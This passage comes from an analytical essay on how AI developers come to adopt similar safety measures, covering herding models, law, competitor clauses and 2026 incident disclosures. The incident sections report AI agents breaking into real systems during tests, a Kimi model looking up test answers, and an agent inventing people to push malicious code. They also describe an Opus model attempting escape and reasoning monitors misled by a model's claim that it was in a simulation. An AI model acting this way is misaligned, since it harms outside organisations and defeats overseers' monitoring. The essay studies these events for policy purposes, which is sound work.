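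Suppose that the heads of safety at two developers must each decide whether a hazard is real. Outsiders initially think each head has a 50 per cent chance of being competent. Competent heads always reach the same conclusion, which is right 80 per cent of the time, while the others guess. The table shows how likely outsiders will think it is that a given head is competent after they learn whether the hazard was real, if they assume that both heads used their own judgment.

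| This head's decision | The other head decided the same way | The other head decided the opposite way |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

If the second head to decide disagrees with the first, their judgments cancel out, so the second head is equally likely to be right by following the first or dissenting. But following gives an average rating of 56 per cent, while dissenting gives 33 per cent. This incentive to follow would disappear if able people made their mistakes independently. A head who was right would then be rated 62 per cent, and one who was wrong 29 per cent, whatever the other had done.

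AI developers may well meet the condition about shared evidence, since they read the same research and sometimes hire the same testers. xAI's draft framework may be an example of reputational herding. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the draft consisted largely of placeholders and that a fuller version did not appear until August 2025. The article is based on the work of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Placeholders do little to reduce risk, but publishing them keeps a company from being the only large developer without a framework. However, xAI had promised to publish a framework and may simply have been late.

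Concern for reputation can also discourage safeguards. Customers notice a delayed product but not an accident that never happened, so a developer that delays when others don't hurts its reputation and gets no credit for the added safety.

### Common practice as a legal standard

Companies also have a legal reason to adopt the same safety measures as their rivals. When someone sues over an accident, courts ask whether the company took reasonable care, and they treat the industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable. Doing less than rivals is therefore riskier than matching them, but matching them is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case about the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges that sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast, although most tug owners didn't supply them either. The judge, Learned Hand,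 reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate the industry's agreed best practices into their safety frameworks. Once enough developers adopt a safeguard, the rest may have to show how they have taken it into account, even if they found little reason to worry in their own tests.

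SB 53 also requires these developers to publish a framework, follow it, and describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has similar requirements for companies that sign it. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

These rules explain much of the similarity between current frameworks, even if no company reacted to an incident or copied another. They cannot explain the earliest frameworks, which predate the rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators therefore adopted a design that a few companies had already tried, and made it harder for other companies to operate without a framework.

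The law does not explain every similarity. SB 53 does not require companies to have two documents, but Anthropic and OpenAI both do. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it instead of submitting its voluntary policy. Gallagher criticises this document as much thinner because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document, which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept its older framework as the foundation. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but both companies also had the same motive, because a promise that goes beyond the law is safer to make in a document that the law does not enforce.

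### Pressure from a government

A government can make developers act alike without passing a general rule. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order in June also called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes these events and regards the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

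Both companies restricted their newest models after the government approached them. Someone who knew only about the restrictions might conclude that one company had copied the other. An order against one developer can still affect another, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for weeks has more reason to agree when officials ask for something milder. That company would be learning about the government rather than about the hazard, and it would not have learned the same thing from a restriction the rival had chosen freely.

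### The same people in several places

Developers can also adopt similar safety measures because they take advice from the same people. METR first proposed these frameworks and now compares companies' versions. Markus Anderljung, who worked on GovAI's brief on competitors, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. In a field this small, one adviser can bring a good idea to several companies and a regulator, without any of the companies studying a rival's policy.

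Outside evaluators who work inside several developers would strengthen this effect. They can see which methods work at one company and recommend them at the next, if their confidentiality agreements allow it. If two developers then adopt the same test, the evaluator may have caused both decisions. But if the second developer agreed only because the evaluator could point to the first, it has copied the first through an intermediary.

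Competition for staff can also lead developers to adopt the same safety measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which Amodei runs, tries to spread its practices through recruiting. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so.

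This would be copying, but it could happen without an incident and without the followers learning whether the practice prevents harm. Amodei has an interest in the claim and gives no example of a practice that spread this way. If the account is right, developers should mostly copy practices that job candidates can see and understand. A published policy would spread faster than a technical control on a company's research computers.

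### Open agreement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies said they would switch their own systems to *post-quantum* encryption, which relies on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

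Anthropic and OpenAI rarely issue joint statements, as Ma noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026). The two published versions open with the same text, except that each company puts its own name first. Companies reacting separately would hardly have chosen the same words, day and deadline. An agreement like this also differs from copying, because neither company has to see the other act before it decides, and each can make its commitment depend on the other's.

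Government pressure also contributed. The companies had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when, and three days earlier the National Security Agency had called for a faster switch to post-quantum encryption. The statement doesn't show whether the companies would have chosen the 2027 deadline without that call, or if each had decided alone.

It is also unclear how independent the discoveries were. Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers found the weaknesses separately, but the companies are withholding the exact dates. Those dates might reveal whether one company started looking because it had learned of the other's discovery. The companies have a good reason to keep them secret, since they could help an attacker work out what the researchers found.

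### Following a rival down

Companies can also converge on weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen frameworks in October 2025, and at least six of them referred to *marginal risk* relative to competitors, which is the risk that a model adds to what rivals' models already make possible. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company can argue that its own strict safeguards no longer make the world much safer.

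The order in which developers adopted the idea resembles copying. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic adopted a much broader clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind added a related passage in February 2025, and OpenAI added a clause in April 2025.

The texts differ considerably, however. Anthropic said that it might lower its safeguards because its contribution to the risk would be small, and promised to press the US government for regulation if it did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter, requiring OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that changing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind said that whether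 it adopted some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but removed that line in September 2025. The companies may have borrowed the idea from one another, or each may have had the same fear of being undercut.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon account for competitors' releases less explicitly. Under their frameworks, the companies assess what a model adds to the tools already available, which could include a competitor's model. A rival's release could therefore move a model below a company's threshold, and the company would need fewer safeguards without invoking a clause that permits the reduction.

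#### The case for the clauses, and against them

The companies' reasoning is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from a model without safeguards, blocking the same request elsewhere may achieve little. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing by using both.

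The argument is much weaker for accidents. Suppose that, with weak safeguards, one conversation in a million ends in dangerous medical advice, and that two companies each handle 100 million conversations a day. If one company weakens its safeguards, about 100 people a day receive dangerous advice. If the other follows, the number doubles, because its users weren't using the first company's model. The risks also add up for models that might escape human control. If two models each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent.

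A company may also misjudge a rival's model or safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic was not sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, and it adopted them as a precaution. It would find a competitor's model even harder to assess, especially since some safeguards are invisible from outside and companies keep others secret. A developer that underestimates a rival's safeguards could try to match them and end up with weaker safeguards than the rival has.

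OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's only slightly limits how far it can weaken them. If its safeguards stopped 95 per cent of attacks and the rival's stopped 60 per cent, the promise alone would allow OpenAI to go down to 61. The requirement not to increase severe harm gives more protection, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met that requirement. Small changes by several developers can also add up. If ten developers each raise the total risk by 2 per cent, it rises by about 22 per cent overall.

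Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause the day after the framework appeared. Williams and colleagues object on legal grounds that a company that has recognised a risk and protected people against it will find it hard to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. They compare the companies to several asbestos mines that exposed the same worker. In some jurisdictions each mine would be liable, even though exposure at the others would still have made the worker ill.

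The companies do not mention commercial pressure as a reason for the clauses, but Williams and colleagues think it may be one, as in the earlier example of a developer that relaxed its safeguard because its main rival had done so.

#### Whether anyone has used a clause

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have announced that it has lowered a safeguard under one of these clauses. The lack of an announcement is most informative about OpenAI, which promised to announce any such change. It is weak evidence about companies that already factor rivals' models into their thresholds, because they would have nothing to announce.

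Anthropic came closest, but it rewrote its policy instead of using the clause. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. The old rules had created great pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

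The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July says that the earlier policy set its safeguards without regard to what other developers did. This overlooks the clause that had allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stated reason for the change is the danger that one careful developer pauses while others race ahead, a situation that the policy says "has not yet arisen". By its own account, then, Anthropic is responding to what it expects competitors to do rather than to anything they have already done.

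The July version also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match or exceed a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could introduce it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. A stronger commitment applies to "highly capable" models, broadly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. If all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risks, Anthropic will match their overall level of safety and delay its own models until it has.

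These commitments may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Even if a future model clearly does, Anthropic will need good evidence about its rivals' safeguards before the stronger commitment applies.

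### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same measure. The frameworks, for example, began with METR and a few companies, spread under a promise with a deadline, and are now backed by law. The table therefore shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only one. It also includes learning from a rival, as in the cascade model, and separate reactions to the same news.

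Of these reasons, a measure's fit to the developer's own risk is the hardest to judge from outside, but companies sometimes explain their choices. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A company that accepts that much overhead and cites its own incident and tests is probably not just copying a rival.

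| Explanation | Order | Timing | Wording | Fit to the developer's own risk | If the leader reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a rival | Others follow a developer they think is well informed | Soon after the rival's measure becomes visible | Similar if the rival published details | Weak, since some developers set their own tests aside | Many followers reconsider |
| Separate reactions to the same news | The most exposed or best prepared act first | Soon after the news, whatever rivals do | Different | Strong | Little changes |
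| Reputational herding | Respected developers first, then those that would stand out | Faster once most have adopted | Similar in the parts that outsiders see | Weak | Followers reverse if they will have company |
| Industry custom in law | Early adopters first, then those that fear liability | Gradual, or after a court ruling | Close to accepted industry terms | Moderate, since courts consider the circumstances | Little changes while most others keep the measure |
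| Legal duty or government pressure | Depends on whom the government targets | Close to a deadline, order or request | Close to the official text | Depends on how well the rule matches the risk | Others keep the measure while the pressure lasts |
| Shared staff and evaluators | Follows people's moves between companies | After hires, reviews or joint projects | Shared phrases and methods | Moderate, if advisers adapt the measure | Little changes unless the advice does |
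| Open agreement | Together | Same day or same deadline | Identical or nearly so | Weak for the shared terms | The agreement may collapse |
| Competitor clause | After a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards | Soon after the release | Refers to competitors | Weak | The reason for lowering safeguards disappears |

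## Where AI incident disclosures depart from the model

AI developers reported break-ins one after another in the summer of 2026, much as Alder, Birch and Cedar chose in turn. In the cascade model, though, each developer runs one test, keeps the result private and makes one choice. The real developers published much of their evidence, several used the same testing company, and all could search their own records before deciding what to do.

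### July to October 2026

On July 21, a week after Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. The models had been taking a hacking test and broke in to look for the answers. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services, and into a few more during other tests.

Anthropic followed on July 30 by disclosing three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs. One Claude model took a company's login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's web application and stopped when it identified the company as real.

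On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported two further cases, both from tests by outside organisations. In a test by Irregular, a model attacked a real website. The other case came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its own account the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Meta disclosed its break-in on August 5.

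Anthropic reported a fourth incident on September 9. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The Wall Street Journal reported the story first.

The next reports were again about OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. By October 10, ABC News had also reported failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives, though Transluce did not confidently attribute these to OpenAI. ABC News also reported that Claude had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

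xAI does not appear to have published a comparable account, although it may have had incidents that it reported privately or not at all. Outsiders have reported problems with its products. In November, Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, described a flaw in xAI's coding agent that exposed data from thousands of users, including the company itself, which now goes by the name SpaceXSI.

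The best-known case involving a Chinese developer was also found by an outsider. Frontier Security, a US company that sells model evaluations, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had looked up the answers to a test online instead of solving it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, a trade article written with AI assistance. Kimi did not break into anything. Chinese developers may have made disclosures of their own that English-language coverage missed.

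### Rivals could read the evidence

In 2026, developers could see much of the evidence behind their rivals' actions as well as the actions themselves. Anthropic described what each model did and when the model identified its target as real, and later published the full transcript of the software package incident. AISI reported the number of test runs, how many went wrong, and its best guesses about the causes.

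Publishing the evidence makes a cascade less likely. Cedar adopted the safeguard despite its own negative test because it had seen Alder and Birch adopt it. If Cedar could also read their test results and both were positive, it would still adopt, and its estimate of the probability that the hazard is real would be 70 per cent instead of 57. But if Birch's test was negative and Birch had adopted on a coin flip, Cedar's estimate would fall to 30 per cent and it would decline.

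Developers could also change their minds, whereas in the model they choose only once. OpenAI called its July 21 findings preliminary and amended them twice within eight days. A cascade is less likely to last when developers can revise their decisions.

Early evidence can still mislead everyone who reads it. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. The models had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

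A rival that acted on the July account would have concentrated on sealing its test environments. By September, it would also have had reason to look at how it trained its models. If several developers had only sealed their test environments, they would have made the same mistake without copying one another.

### One testing company, four developers

The model assumes that each developer's evidence is independent of the others', but four of the developers had incidents in tests that Irregular ran. On August 7, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company's spokesperson said the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The company later said the same of Google's case.

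That description doesn't fit every incident. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which an invented company happened to share its name with a real website and the models had internet access by mistake. This fits the first of Anthropic's incidents and the case that Irregular reported to OpenAI. Google's test also used an invented company with a real company's name. But Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The incidents involving the software package and the web application had nothing to do with a shared name, although both happened in Irregular's tests, with the same mistaken internet access.

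OpenAI appears in the record three times, for different reasons, and only one of them involves Irregular. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test that OpenAI was running itself. In the AISI cases, AISI ran the tests and had deliberately allowed internet access.

Even a small suspicion of a shared cause should change how a rival counts reports. Suppose that n developers each report a positive result from a test that is right with probability p. Let s be the probability that one underlying fault produced all the results, so that together they are worth a single test. The reports should then multiply the odds that the hazard is real by

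[s × p + (1 − s) × pⁿ] / [s × (1 − p) + (1 − s) × (1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose four reports agree, each based on a test that is right 70 per cent of the time. The odds that they are right rise about thirtyfold if the reports are certainly independent, but less than eightfold if there is a 10 per cent chance that they share a fault. If that chance is 50 per cent, the odds rise about threefold, not much more than the 2.3-fold rise that one report would justify.

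Shared evidence therefore makes a cascade less likely among developers that know they share it and more likely among those that don't. In this case they could know, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all named Irregular when they disclosed their incidents.

How much to discount the reports also depends on the hazard. The four incidents all came from one testing company, Irregular, so they are weaker evidence than they look that advanced models in general attack real companies, but stronger evidence that another Irregular client should check its own tests.

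The cases at AISI were not fully independent of one another either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. In one of its two unsanctioned actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents.

### A search for new evidence

Anthropic's review produced the opposite of what we would expect from a cascade, even though OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

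Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on July 23. In a cascade, it would have tightened its controls after seeing OpenAI do so, without searching its own records, because nothing in them could have changed the decision. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests later on July 23, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents that nobody else had reported. The two affected organisations that it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic therefore based its next steps on its own evidence, although OpenAI's news had influenced what it looked for.

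The search also gave other developers new evidence. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27. Irregular then reviewed its logs, told OpenAI on July 29 about the attack on the website, and says it had notified all the relevant developers by the end of the month. The later disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Google about Irregular's tests probably all resulted from this search. OpenAI and Meta had each just learned something about its own model, but someone who saw only the dates might think they had copied Anthropic's disclosure.

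#### When looking is worth the cost

A developer in a cascade may still pay a lot for strong evidence, even though weak evidence would not change its decision. In the earlier example of a $15 million safeguard against a $100 million loss, seeing Alder adopt raises Birch's estimate to 37 per cent. A test that is right 70 per cent of the time is then worthless to Birch, because Birch would adopt even after a negative result.

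Suppose Birch could find out whether the hazard is real by searching its logs. In the 63 per cent of cases where it is not, Birch would save the $15 million, so the search is worth up to $9.5 million. Being able to check makes a cascade less likely if the check is good enough.

Searching logs is a better way to find a problem than to rule one out. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, so it missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found that incident in August while gathering material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

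The first search therefore caught three of the four incidents now known. If Birch's search also missed a real problem a quarter of the time, it would be worth only about $1.6 million, and finding nothing would lower Birch's estimate to 13 per cent, just below the 15 per cent adoption threshold. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, The Next Web doubts that many other developers could search on that scale. Smaller developers may have to rely more on what their larger rivals do, which would make a cascade more likely among them.

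Some developers have planned for such checks. xAI (2026) lists a serious incident among the events that may lead it to run new evaluations. If incidents at rivals count, they would give xAI a reason to gather evidence before choosing a safeguard.

#### Different models, different risks

In the model, the hazard is either real for every developer or real for none. AISI's results suggest that it varies between developers. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are small, some runs had faulty instructions, and what one agent left behind could influence the next, so the gap may not be typical of the two AI models.

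Models from the same developer also differ. Anthropic rebuilt a test with no permitted solution and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

These differences make a cascade less likely, because a follower learns less about its own risk from a rival's decision. The differences matter less for a measure such as sealing a test environment, which protects outsiders from any model.

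### Choosing when to speak

In the model, Alder cannot hide its choice from Birch. A real developer decides whether, when and how to disclose an incident, unless someone else discloses it first. Irregular's clients learned of their incidents at about the same time, except for Anthropic, which learned later, but they made different decisions about disclosure.

| Incidents in Irregular's tests | Developer learned of them | Public | Delay |
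|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | July 23–24 | July 30 | 6 days |
| OpenAI | July 29 | August 4 | 6 days |
| Meta | Late July | August 5 | About a week |
| Google | Late July | September 18 | About seven weeks |
| Anthropic, fourth | August | September 9 | One to six weeks |

Google had decided that its incidents did not require public disclosure because it did not consider them an example of "model misalignment", according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google called them a case of mistaken identity, in which Gemini stopped after realising it had entered a real company's site, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting. Google did contact the companies concerned.

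In July, Anthropic had explained its own incidents in much the same way but published them anyway. The two developers therefore set different thresholds for disclosure, although they had similar evidence from the same tester. Anthropic's change of mind in September also shows the weakness of Google's criterion. A developer may need weeks of analysis to find out whether an incident involved misalignment, so it cannot easily use that criterion to decide whether to disclose the incident promptly.

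Carmakers seem to wait for a rival's recall and then quickly announce their own. The AI disclosures fit this pattern only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic published within a week of learning about their incidents, which left little time to wait for a rival to go first. Three of Google's rivals had disclosed incidents by August 5, but Google said nothing for another six weeks. It may have thought silence was safer than disclosing, even after its rivals had done so.

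Meta said that its model had exploited a weakness "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", as quoted in Cybersecurity Docket's *Meta*. The comparison was accurate as far as outsiders can tell, and it also made the incident seem less remarkable.

A developer's silence is hard to interpret. Google did not comment publicly until September, but Irregular's report was online by mid-August, and Irregular wrote that it had timed the report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". A reader in August would naturally have concluded that no other client had been affected. Suppose a reader initially gave a 50 per cent chance that Google had had an incident, and assumed that a developer with an incident discloses it within a month 60 per cent of the time. After a month of silence, the probability would be 29 per cent. A reader who assumed that developers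 always disclose within a month would put it at zero.

Selective disclosure makes a cascade more likely than full disclosure would, because it hides some of the evidence that might have prevented one. It can also bias the direction of the cascade. If developers announce new safeguards but not incidents, rivals may adopt the safeguards without knowing whether they need them. If developers disclose neither, rivals may conclude that nobody has found a problem.

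Outsiders limit developers' control over disclosure. Hugging Face, AISI, Transluce and the Wall Street Journal each published information before the developer concerned did, or without waiting for the developer to choose the timing. Their reports can break a cascade based on what developers choose to reveal, as public signals can in the model.

### What the disclosures leave out

A developer that wants to copy a rival's remedy needs to know whether it works, but most of the 2026 disclosures described remedies without giving results. In July, OpenAI listed stricter controls on its infrastructure. Irregular said it had fixed all known issues and was adding more layers of protection. AISI promised monitoring that could stop an agent during a test. These steps sound sensible, but a rival could not tell from the announcements how much any of them reduced the risk.

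Anthropic's September assessment is the main exception. Anthropic replayed the July incidents against several kinds of monitoring. New monitors that can block an agent as it works caught the behaviour reliably. Another filter, used in Anthropic's coding product, would have stopped two of the three incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the worst incident because they accepted Mythos 5's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. A rival planning to rely on that last method would learn more from this failure than from announcements. Still, a monitor that catches all three known incidents may miss the next one, which will probably look different.

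Developers say even less about what they tried and abandoned. The notices from OpenAI, the report from Irregular and AISI's summary all list changes made or planned, but no rejected alternatives. Anthropic did report one failed attempt, a search of its training data for a root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Without such reports, several developers could each spend months on a measure that another has already found useless.

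Near misses are the largest omission. Mills, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. The incidents included failed attempts to get round safeguards, and most were not known to have caused harm. Some came from tests in which the developers were trying to make models misbehave, so the total is not a count of near misses.

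Failed attempts show which safeguards held and help to show how common a problem is. The public figures vary widely. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, and Irregular put its incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At AISI, about one run in 12 involved unsanctioned action. These figures do not measure the same thing, because AISI had given its agents internet access and a very hard task, and it counted attempts as well as successes. The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of certain test runs, since those tasks could not be solved without escaping.

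These omissions make developers more likely to copy one another's remedies, even when they have independently confirmed the hazard. Like Cedar, who sees two adoptions but no test results, each developer can see that its rivals have adopted stricter monitoring but not whether the monitoring has worked.

### Duties to report

Developers must now report some incidents by law, so the decision is only partly theirs. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

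According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action, so they would answer several questions that public disclosures leave open.

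Rivals will see little of what these reports contain. The European reports go to the authorities, and the code does not require developers to publish them. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymous, aggregated information, once a year from 2027. New York also plans annual public reports. A yearly total might show that incidents are becoming more common, but it would not help a developer find a fault reported by a rival in its own tests the following week.

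The Californian definition is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes catastrophe materially more likely. The break-ins in Irregular's tests injured nobody, and the models had been told that their target was simulated. Most of the break-ins probably fell outside the definition, so Google may not have broken the law by staying silent for seven weeks.

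The duties also begin only when a developer knows about an incident, as The Next Web points out. Anthropic could not have reported its January incident before August because it had not yet found it. A developer that dislikes reporting could respond by searching less, which would deprive both the regulator and its rivals of evidence. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model bypasses security controls. That rule would be broader than California's but have the same weakness unless it also required developers to look for incidents.

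Deadlines should make it harder for developers to hide behind a rival, and they may lead several developers to report at nearly the same time without any copying. The effect of deadlines on cascades depends on who can read the reports. Detailed public reports would make a cascade less likely. If developers instead treated confidential reports as a substitute for public ones, rivals would see new safeguards without the evidence behind them, and cascades form most easily under that condition.

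## How to detect copying

If developers did form a cascade in this way, an outsider would struggle to tell it apart from separate reactions to the same incident. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the difficulty to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch any number of people in front of mirrors without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or an outside event moves both.

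It is hard to tell copying from other reasons that members of a group behave alike, a difficulty the economist Charles Manski calls the *reflection problem*. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski 1991, published 1993) sets it out formally. People may respond to how common a behaviour is among others in the group, which would include copying. They may respond to other features of the group, as when a developer tightens its security because its rivals have built more capable models, whatever safeguards those rivals use. Or they may resemble one another or face the same circumstances, such as the same alarming news.

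### Seven developers and one incident

Suppose that seven developers each have a 10 per cent chance of adopting a certain measure in any given month, and that they decide independently. The probability that three or more adopt it in the same month is

1 − [0.9⁷ + 7(0.1)(0.9⁶) + 21(0.1²)(0.9⁵)] = 2.6%.

Three adoptions in the month after an incident do not show that developers copied one another, even if that many would be unlikely in an ordinary month, because the incident also gave each developer its own reason to act. If the incident alone raised each developer's chance of adopting to 35 per cent, three or more would adopt 47 per cent of the time without any copying. Only six or seven adoptions would be surprising by the usual standard, which is that chance would produce the result less than 5 per cent of the time.

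That standard would miss most copying. If copying raised each developer's chance of adopting the response from 35 to 60 per cent, six or more would adopt it only 16 per cent of the time. The 35 per cent is also a guess, because nobody can observe what developers would have done if they had seen the incident but not one another's responses. If the true figure were 50 per cent, six or more would adopt the response by chance 6 per cent of the time, and only unanimous adoption would be surprising.

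### Why more data may not help

A larger sample would not solve the problem by itself. In a simple version of Manski's model, an incident directly raises each developer's chance of adopting a measure by d percentage points. Each developer's chance also rises by β points for every point by which the group's average rises. If the developers are otherwise alike, the total rise, m, must satisfy m = d + βm, which gives

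m = d/(1 − β).

If d is 20 and β is 0.5, the total rise is 40 points. The rise is also 40 points if d is 40 and β is zero, meaning that no developer influences another. Even a perfect measurement of the rise couldn't distinguish the two cases. The difference matters to a regulator because persuading one developer to act would move the others only in the first case.

Manski found that researchers can separate influence from the effect of direct causes, such as exposure to a hazard, only if they already know who watches whom and group membership is moderately related to those causes. Suppose that developers of coding agents watch mainly one another, and that developers of consumer chatbots do the same. If every coding developer had high exposure and every chatbot developer had low exposure, researchers could not separate the two effects. If average exposure were the same in both groups, the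 groups would behave alike, and researchers would have no difference in rivals' behaviour to learn from. The informative cases are between these extremes, where a few developers with low exposure belong to a group whose other members have high exposure. If those few adopt a safeguard more often than developers with equally low exposure in the other group, influence becomes a plausible reason.

The dozen or so developers all read the same news, so they may form only one group. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem goes away in a broader model in which people respond to several groups at once. A developer may well pay attention to its closest competitors and, less closely, to everyone else. But to use this model, a researcher would need good evidence about whom each developer watches, which adoption dates alone cannot provide.

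### Measuring how much choices cluster

The best-known measure of clustering comes from the stock market. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, studied 341 managers of pension-fund money. For each share in each quarter, they calculated

H = |B/(B + S) − p| − AF.

B is the number of managers who bought the share on balance, S is the number who sold it, and p is the proportion of buyers across all shares that quarter. Even if managers choose independently, the proportion of buyers for any one share will differ a little from p by chance. AF is the average size of that chance difference, so H should average zero if nobody herds.

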